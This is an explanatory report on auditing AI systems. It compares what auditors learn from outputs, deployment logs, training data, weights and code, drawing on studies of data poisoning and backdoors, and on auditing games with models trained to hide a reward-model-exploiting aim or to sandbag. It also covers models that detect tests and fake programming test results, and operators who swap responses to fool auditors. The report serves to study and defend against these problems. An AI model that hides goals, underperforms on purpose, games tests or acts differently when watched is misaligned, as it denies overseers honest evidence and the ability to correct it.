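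The auditor can also measure how much announcing a test changes a model's answers by running the same questions with and without the announcement, as peralice did. A large difference suggests that good test results may not carry over to real use. A small difference is only weak reassurance, because the model may have suspected a test in both versions. More realistic tests help, but they are hard to build. In a study that included the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that every model could reliably distinguish AISI's test scenarios from records of real use when asked to. That finding doesn't establish whether the models make the distinction unprompted.

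### The auditor tests one system and the public gets another

A model is easiest to test through its developer interface, which lets programmers send it questions, but few voters or nurses use that interface. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) tested six models on questions about American elections. Of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. The study reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which it cautions may lack the standing instructions, filters and election safeguards of the apps that voters use. The apps' answers could therefore be better or worse than the study suggests.

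Meta offers no comparable interface, so the researchers typed all 400 questions into the company's chatbot by hand. Those answers are closer to what a voter would see, but de la Fuente and colleagues warn that the answers are not directly comparable with the rest and that the chatbot may have carried over information from one question to the next. Testing the finished product takes more labour but does not require access to anyone's records.

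Good results can mislead when the developer chooses which version is tested. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena had ranked an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. When it later ranked the downloadable version, that version came 32nd. Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but the ranking was still for a model that nobody could download. Simula raises a milder form of the same problem with Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, where some headline results depend on large computing budgets or on configurations that the public interface doesn't offer.

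A dishonest operator could go further and manipulate what the auditor sees, which researchers call fairwashing when the aim is to make an unfair system look fair. A bank that recognises the auditor's account could send its applications to a fairer model, or return the decision it would have given a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues found that access to a model's internals is decisive for catching swapped responses.

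A bank can also mislead an auditor using only genuine files. Suppose it received 5,000 applications from each of two groups and approved 60% of one and 50% of the other. It gives the auditor 500 files from each group, chosen so that 275 in each are approvals. The auditor finds a 55% approval rate for both groups, and so no gap. If the auditor had drawn 500 files per group at random, the expected gap would have been 10 percentage points, give or take about 6. So the auditor needs the complete list of applications and an independent way to check that it is complete, such as the number of credit checks the bank paid for.

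Explanations can be abused in the same way. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare an online service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for a forbidden reason and gives them an acceptable one. They prove that a person who receives a single explanation can't detect the lie, because for any refusal the service can make up a rule that uses only permitted facts and leads to the same result. A bank that rejects an applicant for her ethnicity could tell her that her income of 28,000 euros is below its minimum of 30,000, and nothing in her case would contradict that.

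An auditor can detect the lie only by comparing cases. If the bank approved another applicant who earned 27,000, the stated minimum income was not the real rule. Paired applications can expose such contradictions, but only if the bank treats the auditor's applications like everyone else's. To judge whether a stated reason truly caused a refusal, an auditor should therefore give little weight to the explanation alone and compare it with the bank's past decisions about real customers.

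### Records that only the operator can supply

An outsider can ask new questions, run targeted searches and test the finished product, but can't examine past events. Suppose the dosing assistant wrongly approved a dose in March and an auditor arrives in June. By then, the developer has updated the model, the hospital has reworded its instructions and a pharmacist has corrected the drug guide. The auditor asks the same question and gets the right answer. That result can't show which change fixed the error or how many other patients the error affected.

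Each of the following records would settle part of the matter:

| Record | What the auditor can check with it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers for the model, filters and software | Whether the tested system is the one that answered in March | The developer may change a model without changing its identifier |
| Log of all questions and answers | How many similar questions got a wrong answer; whether test questions resemble real ones | Someone may have deleted or rewritten entries |
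| Standing instructions, with dates | Whether a warning or rule was in force at the time | The stored copy may differ from what the software sent |
| Passages retrieved for each question | Whether the search supplied the wrong drug entry or the model misread the right one | A link to the drug guide leads to the corrected text, so the log must keep the passage itself |

The most informative evidence tends to disappear first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The complete text that the model received exists only for a moment, and software rarely saves it. The document store lasts longer but changes as people edit it, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that deployers keep dated copies.

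The model version is harder to establish, because the hospital may not know it either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a provider can update a model without telling anyone, after which nobody outside the company can reproduce an earlier answer. They list proving which version produced an answer as an unsolved problem. Until it is solved, the hospital can repeat a fixed set of questions every day and look for sudden changes. This improves the testing, but it can only show that something changed, not what.

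Operators can make records harder to falsify by calculating a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. If the hospital gives an outside body the hash of each day's log that night, the auditor can later confirm that nobody has edited the log since. The hash can't show that the log was complete when the hash was calculated.

An auditor also can't examine records that were never kept. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that information about a system's failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. It argues that developers and regulators should decide during design what information future evaluations will need. The hospital would therefore need to store the instructions, passages and version numbers for every question, starting with the first one a nurse asks.

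## What does seeing the training data add?

The hospital's log records the answer a nurse got in March, but an auditor needs the training data, which the model's developer holds, to find where the model learned the mistake behind it. The auditor can search the data for false medical claims and leaked test questions. If a bank uses a model to make forecasts, the auditor can search for news from after the dates the model was meant to predict. Training data helps the auditor assess claims that a system has no hidden flaw or that a particular answer had a particular cause, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

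### A secret that the data gave away

The best-known evidence comes from an auditing game, an experiment in which auditors search for a flaw that others planted. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then tried to identify the problem.

The secret concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers roughly as a person would. Developers often train chatbots to give answers that these models score highly. The researchers made up 52 scoring errors, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude on documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

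The researchers used the remaining five errors as a test, and the model exploited errors it had never been trained to exploit. The only link between these behaviours was that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. The researchers concluded that it had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to disclose this aim.

Each team could question the model, and all but one received a representative sample of its training data. After letting the teams explore freely, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To succeed, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors. Three teams succeeded, and the team without the data failed.

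Talking to the model produced some clues. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when an auditor asked why, gave depth of flavour as the reason. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. When auditors wrote the opening of a private note and let the model continue it, the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of training documents that described the errors. They could then read the list of errors themselves or ask the model for everything it had learned about them.

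The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret and shows which training passages activate each part most. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and used the tool to find revealing documents in the training data. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for passages similar in meaning to that sentence brought up these documents just as well, so the team hadn't needed white-box access to the model's weights.

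Searching the training data was enough to discover the flaw, but tracing a particular odd answer back to it also required access to the model's weights. When an auditor searched the data for text resembling the chocolate omelette recipe, the search returned other recipes. The sparse autoencoder, run while the model wrote the recipe, pointed to the material on reward models. The researchers then switched those parts of the model's activity on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

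With only four teams, if the data made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. The training data also stated the secret outright, and Anthropic cautions that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real flaw.

How a model learned a flaw can greatly affect how easily an auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found this with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours. Some models learned a behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations that only demonstrated it. An AI auditor used a tool that gave the model many varied texts to complete, and it identified the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on the documents. The tool helped much less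 on models trained on the conversations.

That AI auditor couldn't see the training data, but an auditor who could would probably have the same difficulty. If an assistant is slightly too flattering across three thousand conversations, no single sentence reveals the flaw, so someone would have to notice the pattern. Further trials of the game are now easy to run, because Anthropic has rebuilt the model on an open-weight base and published it with its training data, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that repeat the investigation.

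### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

A hospital has more reason to worry about falsehoods that outsiders put on the web, where developers collect training data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They replaced a small share of it with fake medical articles, trained models from scratch on the result, and compared them with models trained on the clean version.

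The models were small by current standards, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion weights. Reviewers read hundreds of passages the models wrote from prompts such as the name of a condition and the word "treatment". The lowest dose of misinformation that significantly increased harmful passages was 0.001% of the training tokens. According to the article's figures for vaccines, quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, 2,000 fake articles, which cost five dollars to generate, raised harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot adds that the damage spread to medical subjects the fake articles hadn't targeted.

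The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks, which included questions from medical licensing and entrance exams and questions about research abstracts. The benchmarks probably failed to detect the poisoning partly because choosing from listed answers is a different task from writing advice. They are also too coarse to detect an effect of this size. The licensing-exam benchmark has 1,273 English test questions, so chance alone can move a score by two or three percentage points.

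Output testing can also expose the problem, since the reviewers found the harm by reading what the models wrote. But they had a clean model of the same design for comparison. The hospital's auditor won't have one, and so needs some other standard for what a correct answer is.

Alber and colleagues built such a standard from a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts in the form "drug, may treat, disease". The graph held 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts. A language model, GPT-4, breaks an answer into statements of the same form. A second program then matches the terms in each statement to the nearest concepts in the graph, such as "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph doesn't contain the resulting statement, the answer counts as potentially harmful. The program handles negations separately. For "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", it looks for the claim that aspirin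 may treat hemorrhagic stroke, doesn't find it in the graph, and reverses the verdict.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages but also raised many false alarms. Alber and colleagues report in their supplement that 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful and that its verdicts were right 78.1% of the time. It follows that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If the hospital ran it on 1,000 answers of which 50 were harmful, it would catch about 46 of these and also flag some 540 good answers. A pharmacist would then have to read nearly 600 answers instead of 1,000, a modest reduction. The check also wouldn't detect that the assistant allows paracetamol two hours early, because it relies on a database of which drugs treat which diseases.

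Alber and colleagues tested three simpler remedies for poisoned models. They instructed one model to follow the best evidence, supplied it with relevant research abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions with good answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful passages the models produced. They caution that their models had no training in following instructions, so the first two remedies might do better in a commercial product. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that the documents its search retrieves will override what a model learned in training.

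Access to the training data would help an auditor decide where to start. Alber and colleagues sorted the sources in The Pile by whether anyone moderates them. They classed research abstracts and court opinions as stable, and web crawls, forum posts and video subtitles as vulnerable. Names of specific medicines are among the rarest medical terms in the collection. An auditor interested in one drug therefore has fairly little text to check, but a few fake articles can make up a large share of it.

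### How few documents are enough

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights and two trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles. They kept the poisoned share fixed at 0.001%, so the number of articles grows with the training data. Later work suggests that for some flaws, the number needed hardly grows.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They tried to plant a flaw that would make a model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made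 up 0.00016% of the training tokens. When the researchers planted flaws during fine-tuning instead, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a trigger is easier than teaching it a lasting false belief about vaccines, so the 250-document result doesn't show that Alber and colleagues' estimate is too high. An auditor also can't assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are safe, because *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes with its size and with how far training has progressed.

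Souly and colleagues also left open whether such flaws survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the flaw. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a planted flaw can survive clean later training while benchmark scores stay the same, and that larger models were more susceptible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite trend with a different kind of poison, comments that favour one company over its rival. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after instruction training, and one with 709 million weights kept less than 15%. All of these models are far smaller than the ones a hospital would buy, so it's hard to say which trend would hold for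 those.

A developer's filters may not remove planted falsehoods from the training data. Graf and colleagues also simulated filtering, by inserting comments into copies of real web pages and running the pages through the filters of a published training pipeline. They estimate that about 0.13% of crawled pages would carry planted comments into the training data. The filters removed nearly 95% of the altered pages that reached them, but they also removed about 93% of the same kind of page with its original comments. They were screening out poor web pages, so a well-written falsehood on a good page could pass. An auditor who is told that the data is filtered should therefore ask what the filters look for.

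### Searching billions of documents

Modern training sets are too large for anyone to read in full. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*). If 250 of those documents were poisoned, an auditor would have to draw about 38 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and would then have to recognise it as poisoned.

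For the same reason, a sample from the developer may be of little use. A random 0.1% of that collection would be over three million documents, yet there is about a 78% chance that it would contain none of the 250. The auditing teams at Anthropic could work from a sample because the revealing documents were common enough to appear in it. An auditor looking for rarer material needs to be able to search all the training data.

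The data from the last stages of training is more manageable. For OLMo, it comes to 1.7 million documents, about 1/1,800 as many as in the main collection. A company that adapts a model for hospitals may use only a few thousand examples, and an auditor who spent a minute on each could read 5,000 in about two working weeks.

For everything else there are four main ways to search:

| Method | What the auditor starts from | Access needed | What it tends to miss |
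|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | A word or phrase | Data | The same claim in other words or another language |
| Search by meaning | A description of the suspected content | Data | Documents whose subject has no obvious link to the behaviour |
| Matching an answer to the data | An answer from the system | Data and answers | Sources that the model has reworded |
| Estimating influence | An answer from the system | Data and weights | Weak effects spread over many documents |

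A keyword search for "paracetamol" near "four hours" would find many statements about dosing intervals, but it would miss pages that use the American name, acetaminophen, unless the auditor thought to include it. Searching by meaning can find those pages too. A program turns each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the auditor's query and returns the documents whose lists are closest. The auditor still has to suspect a problem to write a query for it, as the omelette recipe illustrates.

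OLMoTrace takes an answer and looks for stretches of it that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual ones and displays up to ten documents containing each one. To make this fast, the software prepares a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. If each step halves the remaining list, finding a place among 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps. The search takes about four and a half seconds for an average answer.

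Suppose the hospital's assistant ran on such a model and wrongly said that a patient could repeat a 1,000 mg dose after four hours. OLMoTrace might find a web page containing that exact sentence. An auditor could investigate the page, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the claim from many other pages that worded it differently, or the nurse's question may have led it to combine two correct facts incorrectly.

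Rewording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after changing the names in it. It worked well enough on pieces of up to about 15 tokens. In longer pieces, each changed name broke the match into short fragments that many documents shared, and the real source no longer ranked first. Medical advice is easy to reword, so a failed search wouldn't rule out the training data as the source.

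Influence estimation tries to measure directly how much a training document contributed to causing an answer. The goal is to estimate how much less likely the answer would have been if the model had never been trained on that document. Researchers could measure this by retraining the model without the document, but doing so for billions of documents is impractical, so they approximate the effect.

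The simplest approximation uses gradients. Let *g* be the gradient of the training penalty for a document, and *h* the gradient of the penalty for the answer under investigation. One training step on the document changes the weights by −*ηg*, where *η* is a small step size. The penalty for the answer then changes by roughly

−*η* (*g* · *h*)

where *g* · *h* means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. Take a toy model with three weights, *g* = (2, −1, 0), *h* = (3, 1, 5) and *η* = 0.001. The sum is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, so the penalty falls by 0.005 and the answer becomes about 0.5% more likely. A negative sum would mean that the document made the answer less likely. Influence functions, the classical method, add a correction for how the rest of the training data would have pulled the weights back.

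Calculating influence functions for a real model involves billions of weights and every training document, which Liu and colleagues consider intractable for trillions of tokens. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that each document's effect is spread so thinly over the weights that noise can hide it. The method it proposes uses gradients of the model's internal activity instead of its weights, and traces unwanted behaviour to particular documents and even phrases. An auditor could reduce the work by using a keyword search to pick a few thousand candidate documents and estimating influence only for those.

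Once an auditor finds a suspicious document, by whatever method, the next step is to question the system about its contents. If a search finds 30 brand names with false dosing advice, the auditor can ask the assistant a few hundred questions about those names instead of testing all 20,000 in the drug dictionary. A wrong answer confirms the flaw. If all the answers are right, the documents probably did little harm, at least for questions worded that way.

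### Data that an auditor may not be allowed to read

Few developers publish their training data. Some of it is proprietary, some is copyrighted or licensed, and some contains personal information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool makes copyrighted, personal and toxic text easier to find, even when the collection is already public. Almost no hospital would accept open access to patient records used to fine-tune a model.

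The auditor doesn't necessarily need a copy of the training data. Any developer that holds its complete training data can run a search tool like OLMoTrace on it, so an auditor could submit searches and see only short passages around each match. The auditor would be relying on the developer to index everything, but could test this by searching for documents known to be in the data, such as those that the supplier of a licensed collection confirms it delivered. The searches would also show the developer what the auditor suspects.

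### Traits that leave nothing to search for

Even with complete access, an audit can miss something a model learned from data that contains no trace of it. Cloud and colleagues reported such a case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A program discards any reply containing anything other than numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

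An auditor who read the student's training data would see numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and reasoning traces. Their filter discarded between 23% and 38% of the data in the number experiments, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), but the student still acquired the preference. Ordinary prose can transmit a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and two of the five animal preferences transferred strongly despite several layers of filtering.

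It is unclear how much this should worry a hospital, because the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the standing instructions. One model's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test used none. These results come from small open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but they used a fine-tuning service whose workings OpenAI doesn't disclose, so the explanation may not apply to those models. The paraphrase experiments tested only a liking for animals, not anything more dangerous.

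In these experiments, the student and teacher usually start as copies of the same model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a trait could also pass through the scores a judging model gave to a student's answers, but detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model from the student. So the auditor should ask which model wrote or scored the training data, what instructions it had when it did so, and whether it shares an origin with the model under audit. A developer can answer those questions without sharing the data.

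Suppose the company that adapted the model trained the hospital's assistant on answers from another copy of the same model, whose instructions favoured one manufacturer's painkillers. Deleting every mention of the manufacturer from those answers might not remove the preference. The auditor could look for it by asking the assistant to choose between equivalent products and comparing its choices with those of the model before the company trained it.

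## What does seeing the weights and code add?

The weights determine everything a model computes, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the training data can still look for a flaw in the model itself. Casper and colleagues made the case for this in 2024, arguing that a finite number of questions can show that failures exist but can't guarantee that none do. An auditor who understood the calculations inside a model could predict how it would treat whole classes of questions, find failures faster, and explain individual decisions more reliably.

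Their paper surveys techniques and doesn't measure how much better an auditor does with the weights than without them. Later experiments have measured this, and the benefit depends heavily on the task. It was close to nil in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026). The researchers trained eight small models to predict how stroke patients would fare from 25 facts about each patient, then planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, such as underestimating the risk for a particular group. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, seeing only its predictions, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Of the 1,089 reported problems that could be checked, 60% failed the researchers' check, mostly because the effect was real but too small to matter.

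When Liu and Yang let GPT-6 Astra see the weights of two of the models, the formulas it wrote to describe them reproduced 95.1% of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. But these models were tiny, and the groups with underestimated risk made up 6% to 13% of patients, so ordinary queries repeatedly triggered the flaw. The result may not hold for language models, which accept far more varied inputs and in which an auditor may be looking for a much rarer flaw.

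### Gradients, probes and retraining

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding any ten tokens to a nurse's question would make the dosing assistant approve a forbidden dose. If the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 500,000 ways to change one of the ten. An auditor who sees only answers has to try these changes one by one, but an auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates for all of them at once how much each would raise the probability of "yes". The auditor then tests the few hundred most promising changes, keeps the best one and repeats.

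The estimates are rough because a gradient describes small adjustments, but a token can only be replaced whole. Casper and colleagues note that this makes gradient attacks harder on text than on images, where a pixel can be made slightly darker. They also say that gradient searches tend to produce gibberish while other methods mostly produce natural sentences, so each finds failures that the other misses. An auditor without the weights can get some of the same benefit by developing an attack on an open-weight model and trying it on the closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open-weight models.

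A gradient search helps test the claim that a system has no hidden flaw. It finds gibberish strings that nurses wouldn't type, so it can't show how often nurses get wrong answers, but someone could hide such a string in a document that the assistant retrieves. The auditor can also skip the input and alter the model's activations directly. If the model still behaves well, it has passed a harder test than any question could provide. If it fails, the auditor has to find out whether any real question could produce the same activations.

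A probe is a small program that learns to recognise something from a model's activations. To build a lie detector, an auditor collects replies already known to be honest or dishonest and records the model's activations for each. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a separate weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the probe's weights until lies get higher scores than honest replies.

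Casper and colleagues describe how probes could help test for unequal treatment. If no probe can tell from a chatbot's activations whether a user is liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably can't pander differently to the two groups. The bank's auditor could likewise try to read an applicant's ethnicity from the activations. But a failed attempt may only mean that the probe was poor, and a successful one doesn't show that ethnicity affected the decision. The auditor would still need paired applications to show that it did.

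Probes can also help with models that recognise tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, in which tools for reading activations found signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, although it mentioned the suspicion in only 0.8%. The 6.5% is an estimate, because there is no independent record of what the model recognised. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to such suspicion in two models and saw some kinds of misconduct increase. Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies before release, wants outside evaluators to have access to activations and permission to fine-tune. Its argument for this access is strongest for claims about deception.

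Retraining can expose abilities that a model doesn't normally display. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team trained models to underperform on purpose and a team of auditors tried to identify them. The models imitated a weaker model so well that the auditors couldn't identify them by testing their answers. Probes of the models' internal activations did better, but the first team's training could make their results misleading. After the auditors trained the models on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models consistently performed at their full ability.

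An honest model may also improve after a demonstration, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But it gives the auditor a better estimate of what the model can do, to compare with its usual answers if it might be doing slightly worse work on purpose. Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back harmful abilities that a developer had trained a model not to show. If a hospital's supplier fine-tunes the model again after the audit, the new training might therefore undo the safeguards that the auditor tested.

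### What the training code and reward rules show

Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from a reward rule, which may be ordinary code or a reward model like those in Anthropic's auditing game. The weights encode the resulting behavior but contain no record of the rule.

Suppose the rule for the dosing model gives one point for a correct yes or no, and nothing for a wrong answer or for replying that information is missing. A model that is 60% sure earns 0.6 points on average by answering and none by asking for the missing fact. Training therefore teaches it to guess. If a wrong answer costs two points instead, a model with probability *p* of being right earns on average

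*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2

which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. An auditor who has read the first rule knows to test the assistant on questions that leave out the patient's last dose.

The code also shows which data the developer filtered out and at what stage. According to Casper and colleagues, details of the method can reveal shortcuts, such as relying on human raters who don't represent the people who will use the system. If a developer says it has repaired a fault, an auditor can judge the repair much better with the weights from before and after the repair and the data used to make it. The developer's fine-tuning code also saves the auditor time, because finding settings that work can take weeks or months.

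Code and documents are most useful for checking claims about causes and compliance, such as whether the developer knew of a fault and how it responded. But the auditor needs evidence that the developer ran the code it handed over.

### What access is worth compared with data and computing

Goyal and colleagues measured the value of access by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model's internals the auditing network received, how many queries it had, and how much computing power it had, measured by its number of weights. Access ranged from the audited model's final output back through the activations of its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation before the output.

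| Audit | Models audited | What helped most | What helped little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger auditing network | Seeing internals |
| Detect that the developer returned the response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing internals | More than about 100 queries per model; a larger network |
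| Detect lies | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Seeing one hidden layer | Seeing further layers; a larger network |

In the fairness audit, using more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the auditing network was reasonably large. Enlarging the network cut the error by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. Goyal and colleagues explain that the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information. A bank's auditor who can negotiate only limited access should therefore ask for more test applications before asking for the weights.

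The other two audits use AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Suppose a detector scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two honest replies at 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query about one applicant with the model's genuine response to another. Goyal and colleagues made the swap hard to spot by choosing the most similar applicant who had received the opposite decision with about the same confidence. When the auditor saw only the final decision, the AUROC stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the amount of computing. The decision alone doesn't reveal the swap because "approve" is a plausible response to almost any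 application.

Seeing the raw score behind the decision raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it preserves details of the application that later layers lose. These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, though that average includes auditors with very few queries and very small networks. A developer who swaps decisions could also invent activations. Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder because the invented values would have to be consistent across layers, but the auditor would need a capable network and many samples to detect them. An auditor who runs the weights on a separate machine avoids the risk of invented activations, but must check that the bank uses those weights.

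For the lie detector, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which models, some of them instructed to deceive, judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if a model instructed to deceive gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer.

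Goyal and colleagues describe trade-offs between data and access with level curves, which join combinations of resources that achieve the same score, as contour lines on a map join points of equal height. If a curve runs from much data and little access to little data and much access, an auditor can substitute one for the other. For lie detection, more data usually made up for only part of the missing access. Thirty times as many conversations did not quite compensate for one missing layer, though on the Mistral model the substitution was complete. For swapped decisions, nothing could replace access when the auditor saw only the decision.

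A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of honest replies would typically have an AUROC of about 0.96. If 100 of a bank assistant's 10,000 answers are lies, the detector would catch 90 and also flag 990 honest answers.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one unfamiliar kind, in which models changed their usual answer when a user stated a harmful purpose, the detectors for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Training on more conversations usually made detection of unfamiliar lies slightly worse. The detectors may have partly learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, but a bank's assistant that misleads a customer may have no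 such instruction.

These results come from one kind of auditing network, and another method might achieve more with the same resources. The classifiers in the first two audits had only five inputs, so the exact figures from those audits won't carry over to a commercial language model. But the explanation of the fairness result doesn't depend on a model's size.

### Talking to the model can work better

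An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has a harder task than any of those three. Sheshadri and colleagues studied this task using the 56 models in AuditBench, which have hidden behaviours such as inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They had also trained the models not to confess. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

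With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all worked by getting the model to write text in unusual ways:

| Tool | What the auditor must be able to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Write messages and standing instructions | 35.5% |
| Prefilling | Dictate the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| User sampling | Have the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
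| Text completion | Submit plain text for the model to continue, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

The last three figures depend on a second model that wrote many varied prompts for the auditor. Without those prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat. User sampling was particularly good at exposing models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to write a user's message, these models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor followed up on that clue.

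Sheshadri and colleagues class these tools as black-box because they don't use activations, but many products don't offer the features the tools require. An auditor using a nurse's screen couldn't dictate the start of a reply or even change the standing instructions. An auditor who runs the weights can do both, so even black-box tools may require the weights.

Tools that did look inside helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, the auditor did slightly worse with them than with ordinary chat. Success fell to 22.3% with one tool, which altered a model's activations to make it more honest. Models often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, so the auditor wasted time on false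 leads.

The AI auditor caused some of these failures. In one case, the model had a hidden habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, the type of tool that helped a team in Anthropic's auditing game, pointed to material about the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it. AuditBench measures what one AI auditor achieved with the weights, so a better investigator might learn more from the same access.

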